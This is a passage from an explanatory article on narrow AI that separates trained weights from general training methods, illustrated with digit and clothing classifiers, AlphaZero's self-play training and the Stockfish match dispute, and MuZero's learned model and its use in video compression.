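# Narrow trained weights and general training methods in specialised AI

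## The parts of a trained AI system, and which of them can be narrow

A narrow AI system is a trained system that is competent in only one domain, meaning a field of related tasks such as chess, speech recognition, or predicting the shapes proteins fold into. A champion chess program, for example, cannot read a chest X-ray. People usually contrast narrow systems with general systems, which can handle many kinds of task, and with superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

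"Narrow" in this sense describes what the finished system can do, not how engineers made it. They make it by training, and some parts of the training process depend on the domain far more than others. For example, DeepMind used a single training algorithm to produce AlphaZero's separate players for Go, chess and shogi.

### What goes into a trained system

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what the finished system does. Each artificial neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, writes the output of neuron j as o_j = σ(Σ x_i w_ij), where x_i are the incoming numbers, w_ij the weights and σ the simple function. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021),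 compares the weights to knobs that change how the program behaves when they are turned. A program with every knob fixed is a model, and all the models the knobs allow make up a family.

The *architecture* determines which family that is. It is the layout of the network: its layers, how they connect, and what shape of data they take in and give out. It sets the number of weights but not their values. For example, Plaat prints modern code for LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The function that builds the network takes the weights as an optional argument, and a programmer who leaves them out gets an untrained network with the same layout.

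The *training objective* is a formula that scores the network's answers during training, usually with lower scores being better. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) divides it into a loss, which measures error on the training data, and a penalty, for instance on large weights. The *training algorithm* is the procedure that changes the weights to improve the score. It consists of an initialiser, which picks the starting values, and an optimiser, which changes them step by step. Most optimisers for neural networks are versions of gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

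*Hyperparameters* are settings that people choose before training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the term for settings of both the architecture, such as the number of layers, and the training process, such as the strength of the penalty. A training algorithm can fail entirely if its hyperparameters are badly chosen.

Another part is the *data*, the examples that training starts from. For a system that learns from reward, a *simulator* can replace a fixed data set. The rules of chess written as code are a simulator, because they produce new positions and results for as long as the program keeps playing.

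*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a thesis on deep learning, describes how these parts fit together. A task is a function from inputs X to outputs Y, and the space of all such functions is normally far too large to search directly. An architecture is a way of moving through a good part of that space. The data are partial information about the function one wants, and the loss measures how far the current function is from it.

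The remaining parts lie outside the mathematics. *Infrastructure* means the chips, clusters and software on which training runs. Neural network training consists mostly of matrix operations, and graphics processors (GPUs) do these orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors, whatever the matrices represent. Free software packages such as TensorFlow and PyTorch supply ready-made versions of the common algorithms. Plaat suggests that these packages may have contributed to the deep learning breakthrough, alongside better algorithms, large data sets and computing power. *Know-how* is what the staff have learned about making all this work. Training a network on a new problem takes some skill, because the network may memorise its training examples instead of generalising from them, or the signal that should correct its early layers may shrink to almost nothing as it passes back through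 the later ones.

A *training method* consists of an architecture, a training objective and a training algorithm. It produces the weights but does not include them. Developers treat the two separately when they decide what to publish. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) distinguishes "open weights" releases, which include the weights and the code to run them but not the training data, from fully open releases, which also include the data, the architecture and the training code.

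### One small classifier

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) described MNIST as the most widely used test bed in deep learning. They trained many classifiers on it, including a network with one middle layer of 100 neurons, which is small enough to follow in full.

Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 brightness values. It outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. Every input connects to every middle neuron, and every middle neuron connects to every output, for a total of 79,400 connections. Each middle and output neuron also has one extra adjustable number, as is standard, which brings the network to 79,510 weights.

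A typical training run starts with small random values for all 79,510 weights. At this point the outputs carry no information, and each digit gets a probability of roughly 0.1. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is here minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct digit. It is about 2.3 for the untrained network and about 0.1 once the correct digit gets a probability of 0.9. For each batch of images, the optimiser works backwards from the output layer to calculate how the loss depends on each weight, then shifts all the weights slightly. The run repeats this over many passes through the training images until the loss has dropped far enough. After training, Xiao and colleagues' network classified about 97 percent of the test images correctly.

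Training produces a file of 79,510 numbers. The resulting system is plainly narrow, since it returns a digit even when a user gives it a picture of a shoe.

### The same run with clothes

Xiao and colleagues at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, wrote their paper to offer a harder replacement for the digits. Their data set, Fashion-MNIST, has 70,000 greyscale images of items such as T-shirts, trousers and ankle boots. Like the digits, the images are 28 by 28 pixels and fall into ten classes. To switch between digits and clothing, a user changes the web address from which the program fetches its data and runs the training again.

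| Part | What happens when clothing replaces digits |
|---|---|
| Data | New images and new labels |
| Weights | New values, from a fresh random start |
| Architecture | Same: 784 inputs, 100 middle neurons, 10 outputs |
| Training objective | Same |
| Training algorithm | Same |
| Hyperparameters | Same in this experiment; other researchers adjusted theirs |
| Infrastructure | Same |
| Know-how | Mostly the same, plus knowledge of clothing for the labels |

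The retrained network got 87.1 percent of the clothing images right, ten points below its score on digits, but most of the gap seems to come from the task. Nearly every classifier in Xiao and colleagues' comparison did worse on clothing, including types that are not neural networks, and the best of them reached 89.7 percent. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), which uses both data sets, attributes the difficulty to the more complex shapes and textures of the clothes. Other architectures also worked after the switch from digits to clothing. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) reran an earlier case study's model on the clothing images and reached 89.95 percent, within the range of 87.6 to 92.5 percent for standard networks of similar complexity.

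This is about as easy as a change of domain can get, because the new data had been prepared to fit the method. Xiao and colleagues put every product photograph through a seven-step conversion (trimming, shrinking, sharpening, inverting the brightness and so on) to match the format of the digits, and Zalando's fashion experts had labelled the products by hand. The method therefore needed no adjustment. When the format differs, the architecture has to change. Xiao and colleagues also considered an extended version of MNIST that includes letters, and noted that the extra classes would require a change to the network. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests that a step as large as moving from wake-word recognition to image captioning might require a different family of models.

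Hyperparameters are somewhere between narrow and general, since settings that suit one domain are at best a first guess for another. *Neuron-Specific Dropout* (2022) kept its architecture for the clothing images but doubled each layer's width from 128 neurons to 256. *Logical Interpretations of Autoencoders* (2019) reused its best digit model's settings unchanged and got only 75 percent on clothing. The paper gives several possible reasons, chiefly the greater complexity of the images, so the result can't be blamed on the settings alone.

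### Weight transfer and method transfer

A system's weights and its training method can be transferred to another domain separately. *Weight transfer* means using weights trained in one domain in another, with or without further training. *Method transfer* means using a training method from one domain to train new weights in another. The clothing experiment above was method transfer, because it did not use the digit weights.

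A system's weights can fail to transfer even when its training method transfers well. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024) measured both on the same images in *SOAK*, though their main aim was a general procedure for finding out how similar two parts of a data set are. They used a linear classifier, which is simpler than a neural network because it has no middle layer. In one condition, they trained it on one data set and tested it on the other without further training. In the comparison condition, they trained the same algorithm from scratch on the data set used for testing. Between digits and clothing, the error rate was 77.5 to 84.7 percentage points higher in the first condition than in the second. Judging by the scores of similar linear classifiers in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the total error in the first condition was near 90 percent, which is what random guessing among ten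 classes would give.

The failure is partly built into the test, because the classes do not correspond. The fourth output stands for the digit 3 in one data set and for a dress in the other. Hocking and colleagues' other comparison is more informative because the classes match exactly. They tested weights from MNIST on EMNIST digits, and vice versa. EMNIST's digits are also handwritten but were preprocessed differently. With all the images upright, borrowed weights still raised the error rate by 36.7 to 38.8 percentage points. When the EMNIST images were on their side, the increase was 73.2 to 74.7 points. So these weights were narrower than "digit recogniser" suggests, because they depended on how the digits had been cropped and turned.

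A linear classifier is also the least favourable case for weight transfer, because it has no inner layers whose partial results, such as the detection of an edge or a curve, might be useful elsewhere. A deep network has such layers, and further training on a little data from the new domain can make use of them. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of transfer can occur without the other, but it does not show that weights never transfer.

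### The claim under examination

Even if a trained system has narrow weights, and so is competent in only one domain, its architecture, training objective and training algorithm may also work in other domains.

Although that inference fails, some methods are in fact narrow. Older chess programs scored a position s with a formula like h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + …, in which programmers designed each feature f by hand from their knowledge of chess. A program could tune the coefficients c automatically, but the features would be of no use for recognising speech. According to Plaat, hand-made features generalise poorly to other domains, whereas networks that find their own features have worked well in many, although people typically have to retrain them for each one. How far that holds for today's specialised systems has to be tested system by system.

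Applying a method to a new domain still takes work. The clothing images had to be converted and the network needed wider layers, and Plaat observes that for many domains researchers spend much time finding an architecture that works at all. Some of the effort that once went into designing features by hand now goes into designing networks.

A narrow project contributes to general AI only if something it produces, such as a better training algorithm or more capable infrastructure, proves useful outside its domain and reaches people who use it there. Someone who trains a clothing classifier with a standard network uses a general method without improving it, and produces a set of weights that sorts clothes.

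The distinction matters because some proposals to prohibit superintelligence exempt narrow AI, either explicitly or through their definitions. One example is the US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A protein-structure predictor would ordinarily meet neither test. The clause on easy modification covers more than a system's present behaviour, but modifying a trained system is different from training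 a new one by the same method. An exemption based on what a model does therefore doesn't address how its developers made it, or whether they could use the same architecture, training algorithm and computing cluster to make something much more general.

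## AlphaZero: one training algorithm for Go, chess and shogi

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Retraining a digit classifier on clothing was easy because the new images had the same format as the old ones. Go and chess have different boards, pieces and moves, so AlphaZero is a harder test of whether a training method can carry over to a new task.

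DeepMind first developed the method for Go alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. In a December 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero as a more general version of the same program. The journal *Science* published their revised paper a year later as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

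### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero learns by playing games against itself. A neural network suggests moves, and a search improves on those suggestions to choose which move to play. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the games' results more closely, and the improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

The network takes a board position s and outputs p and v, or (p, v) = f_θ(s) in the papers' notation, where θ is the network's weights. p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. v is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

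The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising sequences of moves and averages the estimated value of the positions they reach. It consists of many passes, or simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move a with the highest total Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages for every move on the path. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions found so far beyond move a. U(s, a) is a bonus for exploration:

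U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The sum counts visits to all moves b from the same position, and the constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large for a move with a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as the move's visits increase, so the search eventually chooses moves mainly by their average value Q.

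Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 60 visits and an average value of 0.05, B has 30 visits and 0.20, and C has 10 visits and −0.20. With c_puct at 1.5, the totals come to about 0.17 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.07 for C. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network's first choice was A. (The 1.5 comes from Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, who had to pick a value for their own version of the program because DeepMind's papers did not specify one.)

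In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move it played. The share of visits each candidate move received gave a second list of probabilities, π. If moves A, B and C received 160, 560 and 80 visits, then π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). During training the program picked its move at random according to the probabilities in π, which kept the games varied. In matches it played the most visited move.

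The search probabilities π usually favour much stronger moves than the network does by itself. Silver and colleagues measured the gap for the largest version of AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. The network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. π is a useful training target because it gives the network stronger play than its own to imitate.

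When a self-play game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game then becomes a training example consisting of s, π and z. The training objective is the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| z | Actual result for the player to move | 1 |
| v | Network's estimate of that result | 0.1 |
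| π | Search's move probabilities | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| p | Network's move probabilities | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| c | Strength of the penalty on large weights | 0.0001 |
| ‖θ‖² | Sum of the squares of all the weights | 1,000 |

Apart from c, which is AlphaGo Zero's setting, the values on the right are only an illustration.

### One update with numbers

The player in the example won, so the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term multiplies each search probability by the natural logarithm of the matching network probability, sums the products and reverses the sign: −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.14. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in the digit classifier, except that the target is a spread of probabilities instead of one correct answer. The penalty adds 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, for a total of about 2.05.

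Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each output. For v, the slope is −2(z − v) = −1.8, so raising v lowers the loss. The probabilities come from three raw scores inside the network, and the slopes for those scores are p − π = (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). The score for B should therefore go up and the other two should go down.

A real optimiser changes the weights, but the arithmetic is shorter if we assume it can change the outputs directly, by 0.1 times each slope. Then v rises from 0.10 to 0.28, and the move probabilities shift from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.487, 0.314, 0.199). The sum of the first two terms falls from 1.95 to 1.64. The penalty also shrinks all the weights slightly. With the same step size, a weight of 0.5 loses 0.00001.

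The result of one game is poor evidence about any single position in it, since the winner may have played badly at that point and recovered later. Each training step therefore averages over a batch of 4,096 positions, and over millions of games v settles near the average result from similar positions.

The loss needs a list of possible moves and a numerical result, and contains nothing about stones, pawns or territory. But the method has limits. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues said it applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board. Go, chess and shogi are all games of this kind.

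### What DeepMind took out of the Go program

AlphaGo Zero relied on the symmetry of Go, which chess and shogi lack. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of any position, and the best move is the same in each. AlphaGo Zero made a training example from each version. It also rotated or reflected the position at random each time the search used the network to evaluate it, so that errors tied to one orientation would average out. In chess, pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero uses neither technique, even when it plays Go.

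Under the rules DeepMind used, Go games end in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. Chess and shogi games can also end in a draw, and many people believe that perfect play in chess leads to one, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead.

Silver and colleagues also removed an evaluation step that was not specific to Go. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of them. AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest weights for self-play.

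AlphaZero kept other choices that DeepMind had made for Go. An automated procedure had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings to improve its self-play at Go, and AlphaZero reused those settings for all three games with no tuning for chess or shogi. It also kept the same architecture, a convolutional network, which applies the same small group of weights at every point on the board. The network's design came from image recognition. Convolution suits Go well because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are next to each other. It suits chess less well because a pawn may move two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

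The chess and shogi versions of AlphaZero learned with a network architecture and search settings chosen for Go. Their success is therefore stronger evidence that the method is general than it would have been if DeepMind had tuned everything separately for each game.

### What still differed between the games

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
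| Moves in the output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Exploration noise (α) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Rules | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Self-play games (preprint) | 21 million | 44 million | 24 million |
| Training time (preprint) | 34 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |

An input plane is a grid the size of the board that records one kind of fact, such as where White's knights stand. In chess, each position takes 12 planes for the two players' six types of piece, and two more to record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes the last eight positions, which makes 112 planes. Another seven cover the player's colour, the number of moves so far, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Go needs only one plane for each player's stones in each of the eight positions, plus one for colour.

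A Go move is one of 361 points or a pass. In chess, the network chooses a square to move from and one of 73 ways to move, such as two squares diagonally to the north-east, which gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 move options. Shogi requires more move options than chess, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero.

DeepMind had to design these encodings for each game, but the work seems to have mostly required knowing the rules. Other encodings could also work. Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, and found that training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

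Exploration noise makes the program try unusual moves in training. Before each search, the program mixes random numbers into the network's move probabilities for the current position. In AlphaGo Zero, the mixture was 75 percent network and 25 percent noise. The setting α controls how the noise is spread, with a small α concentrating it on a few moves. DeepMind made α smaller for games with more legal moves, so this setting also came from the rules rather than from expert advice about strategy. DeepMind also used typical game length to set a limit after which the program stopped a chess or shogi game and scored it as a draw.

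The rules of each game were the largest piece of knowledge that DeepMind gave AlphaZero. The program used them to work out which position each move in its search would lead to, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules therefore acted as a perfect simulator, and few practical problems have a comparable one. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned a substitute for the rules during training.

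### The results of December 2017

DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights and training for 700,000 steps. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks) to generate the self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the weights.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. These times are short because self-play ran on 5,000 chips. Four hours of self-play on that hardware amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

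The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo were both specialised by design. Stockfish scored positions with hand-made features such as king safety and pawn structure. It also had a database of solved endgames and many rules for deciding which moves to skip. AlphaZero used none of these techniques. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Older chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than programs like Stockfish, which use alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes that both sides will play the best move it can find, and passes the value of that line back to the current position. Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo tree search worked better with a neural network because it averages the network's evaluations, so many of the network's occasional large mistakes cancel out. Alpha-beta search tends to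 carry the largest of these mistakes back to the current position.

Each fully trained version of AlphaZero then played a 100-game match at one minute per move. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It did not play DeepMind's larger version, which had trained for 40 days and was much stronger. The match therefore compares the general method with the Go-specific one after a fairly short training run, and does not show which would be stronger after a long one.

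### The Stockfish dispute and the 2018 version

Many chess players and programmers objected to the conditions of the Stockfish match. The most detailed criticism came from Tord Romstad, one of the original authors of Stockfish, in a statement that Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed in full. Romstad had four complaints about the set-up:

- A fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless. Its developers had put much effort into having it spend longer on critical positions.
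- The version was a year old.
- It ran on far more search threads than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already analysed, was much too small for that number of threads.

He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. He called the figure of four hours' learning "highly misleading" given the hardware. He said the whole match compared "apples to orangutans", because one program ran on ordinary computers and the other on custom chips that nobody could buy.

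The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura made a similar point about hardware, telling Doggers that Stockfish had been running on the equivalent of his laptop. He also objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a prepared database of first moves, and called the match "dishonest", according to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. He still thought AlphaZero would have won if Stockfish had had better conditions, but by a smaller margin.

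For the *Science* version, DeepMind played new matches under different conditions.

| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips updating the weights | 64 TPUs | 16 TPUs |
| Go training time | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Length of chess match | 100 games | 1,000 games |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
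| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Chess: wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Shogi: games won | 90% | 91.2% |
| Go: games won | 60% | 61% |

The new time limits let Stockfish manage its own clock, and its 44 cores matched the standard set-up of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which it had won in 2016. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reported that Stockfish also had access to endgame databases. To address the complaint about Stockfish's age, DeepMind played a further match against the development version from January 2018, with nearly the same result. In another match, Stockfish had a strong opening book and, according to Pete, won a substantial number of games with White, though AlphaZero still won the match. DeepMind had slightly randomised AlphaZero's opening moves in that match to avoid repeating games, and Silver and colleagues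 noted that this caused some of its losses.

The hardware complaint is harder to settle. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero would be very slow without them or similar chips, so no match on equal hardware was possible. AlphaZero played with four first-generation TPUs, and Silver and colleagues compared one of these to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) put the Titan V's performance close to that of a 1,200-dollar card, far below a supercomputer's. Matches with unequal thinking time offer a rough check. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much as AlphaZero. If faster hardware helps about as much as a proportional increase in thinking time, AlphaZero's hardware advantage would have to be more than tenfold to explain the result.

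Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 percent of games to 84 percent. AlphaZero's score, counting a draw as half a point, fell from 64 percent to about 57 percent, although ChessBase described the two results as roughly the same. By the standard Elo formula, its lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. Longer thinking time may itself produce more draws, so it isn't clear how much of the original margin came from a badly configured opponent. DeepMind published only 210 of the 1,000 games, which limits what outsiders can check.

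I think the dispute was about how much stronger AlphaZero was, and that hardly anyone doubted it had learned to play chess at a superhuman level. Romstad's own comments fit this reading.

Romstad himself wrote that both AlphaZero and Stockfish showed superhuman ability, and that the adaptability of AlphaZero's approach to new domains opened "exciting possibilities". A draw with Stockfish would have been almost as good evidence as a win that a training method can carry over from Go.

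Both versions trained for 700,000 steps, but Go training took about nine times as long in the later one. AlphaZero needed 30 hours to surpass the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo, up from eight, although it took fewer steps (74,000 against 165,000). In the preprint, exploration noise was the only training setting that varied between games. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues reported that the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the changes to the weights are at each stage of training, also varied.

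### A shared method and separate weights

The training method used for Go also worked for chess and shogi, with new encodings, new rules and one or two changed settings. It was reliable, as Silver and colleagues got similar performance from every independent training run.

Other developers could also use the method without DeepMind's weights. Tian and colleagues at Facebook AI Research rebuilt the program for Go from the published papers, at a time when DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained models. They had to choose several settings that the papers left out, including the number of recent games to keep for training. Their main run used 2,000 graphics processors and reached superhuman strength in nine days. An earlier prototype, trained with a mixture of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The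 Go project LeelaZero spread the work over many volunteers' computers and also reached a superhuman level.

DeepMind's publicity blurred the difference between the training method and the trained weights. In the blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) introduced the program as "a single system" that had mastered three games. They observed that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified tasks, and presented AlphaZero as an important step towards overcoming this. But the experiments did not test any trained player on a modified task. The chess player was trained and tested only on chess, and DeepMind trained a new player for shogi from random weights.

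The papers therefore do not show whether any of the Go weights would help with chess. The Go network could not accept a chess position as input, because its first layer takes 17 planes and a chess position is encoded in 119. Its output also cannot represent a knight's move. An engineer could replace the first and last layers, keep the ones between, and measure whether the network learned chess faster than one starting from random weights, but DeepMind reported no such comparison for AlphaZero.

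## MuZero and later systems: the method extended beyond board games

AlphaZero's search depended on being given the rules of each game. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches with a model it learns during training. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues tested it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari 2600 video games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Researchers have since applied MuZero and related methods to video compression, mathematics and Minecraft.

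### What MuZero removes

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search uses a neural network for all three. The program still blocks illegal moves in the current position, but deeper in the tree it relies on the network, which quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in real games. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

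DeepMind still needed a working version of each game to train MuZero, because during self-play some program has to accept its moves, return the new positions and report the winner. But MuZero does not need to try out hundreds of moves on the real game and take them back before it chooses one. Taking moves back is easy in chess but usually impossible with a robot or a factory. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave robotics and industrial control as examples of fields where earlier search programs could not be applied directly.

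MuZero's network consists of three functions, where k counts imagined steps from the present:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns the observations so far into a *hidden state*, which is a grid of numbers.
- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

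The hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen. For Atari, h reduces the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, about 1.2 million numbers, to 9,216 numbers. It can discard anything that doesn't help to predict rewards, values or good moves.

### One search

Suppose the player in a maze game can go left or right. After h turns the recent frames into s⁰, f assigns a probability of 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right.

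The first two simulations cover one direction each. For left, g predicts no immediate points, and f estimates the value of the resulting state at 10 points. MuZero discounts future points by a factor of 0.997 per step, so the estimate for left is 0 + 0.997 × 10 ≈ 9.97. For right, g predicts 5 immediate points and f estimates the value of the next state at 8, so the estimate is 5 + 0.997 × 8 ≈ 12.98.

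The search then rescales the averages so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds an exploration bonus much as AlphaZero's search does. Scores in some Atari games stay below a hundred and in others reach a million, so without rescaling the same bonus could dominate one game and hardly matter in another.

Right is now ahead of left, 1 to 0. Left has a larger bonus, but not by enough to close the gap, so the third simulation goes right again and continues one step further, up a corridor. For that step, g predicts no points and f gives a value of only 1, perhaps because a ghost is close. The total for this path is 5 + 0 + 0.997² × 1 ≈ 5.99, which lowers the average for right to about 9.49. This is just below the value for left, so the fourth simulation goes left.

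The real game does not advance during the search. After 50 simulations, MuZero chooses an action based on how often the search visited each one. The game then returns a new screen and any points, and MuZero begins a new search.

### Training over five imagined steps

For each training example, the program picks a moment from a stored game and encodes it with h. It then applies g five times, using the five actions that the player actually took next. At the starting point and after each step, it compares the network's predictions with the record:

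l = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to 5

Here u is the observed reward, π is the list of move probabilities from the search at that point in the game, and z is the value target. In board games, z is the final result. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so z is instead the points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The gradients run back through all five steps, so training updates h, g and f together. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with a real position.

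### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi. In Go it slightly exceeded AlphaZero, although its network did less computation for each position in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero in Go with 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Using its learned model, it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

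Researchers score Atari programs on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human tester's performance. MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041 percent and its mean was 4,999 percent. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921 percent and a mean of 4,025 percent, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. R2D2 is *model-free*, meaning that it learns which actions work well without learning to predict what they lead to.

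Despite these averages, MuZero failed completely at some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0, while the human tester scored 4,753. In Venture, it averaged 0.4 points against the human's 1,188. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, and a program that never reaches the first one has no reward to learn from.

DeepMind trained a new network for each game, as it had with AlphaZero. It also used different settings for board games and Atari:

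| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Positions per training batch | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Loss for the value | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 601 bins |
| Value target | Final result | Ten steps of points, plus an estimate |
| Choice of training positions | Uniform | More often those with large errors |
| TPUs for self-play | 1,000 | 32 per game |

MuZero used a different loss for Atari because squared error was less stable when reward sizes varied from game to game. MuZero is therefore one method with two configurations. Researchers had to work out the second, which the 57 Atari games then shared.

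Search also helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, where longer searches made it far stronger. Atari scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. The program played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

Search still mattered during Atari training. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, a version of MuZero trained with R2D2's objective and without search learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Search seems to have helped mainly by providing training targets that the network had learned to match by the end.

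In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the learned model by training small versions of MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. The pictures got worse the further ahead the model predicted. They deteriorated faster in Atari games, where small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout blurred or vanished. In Go, averaging over many predicted positions cancelled much of the error in the values. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, searches of thousands of simulations made play worse. The networks were far smaller than DeepMind's, so the point at which more search worsens play may differ, but the pattern fits DeepMind's results.

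### Video compression as a game

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used MuZero on a task with no opponent and no natural score. VP9 is a common format for online video. The encoder assigns each frame a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the frame is stored. Lower numbers give a better picture but use more bits. The aim is the best quality for the whole video within a target size, so bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a busy ending.

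The team treated encoding a video as a game and choosing the number for the next frame as a move. The reward was harder to design because a good quality score for a static interview would be out of reach for a football match. The standard formula for combining quality and size needed a different setting for each video and each target, and it gave poor results when the team tried it with MuZero.

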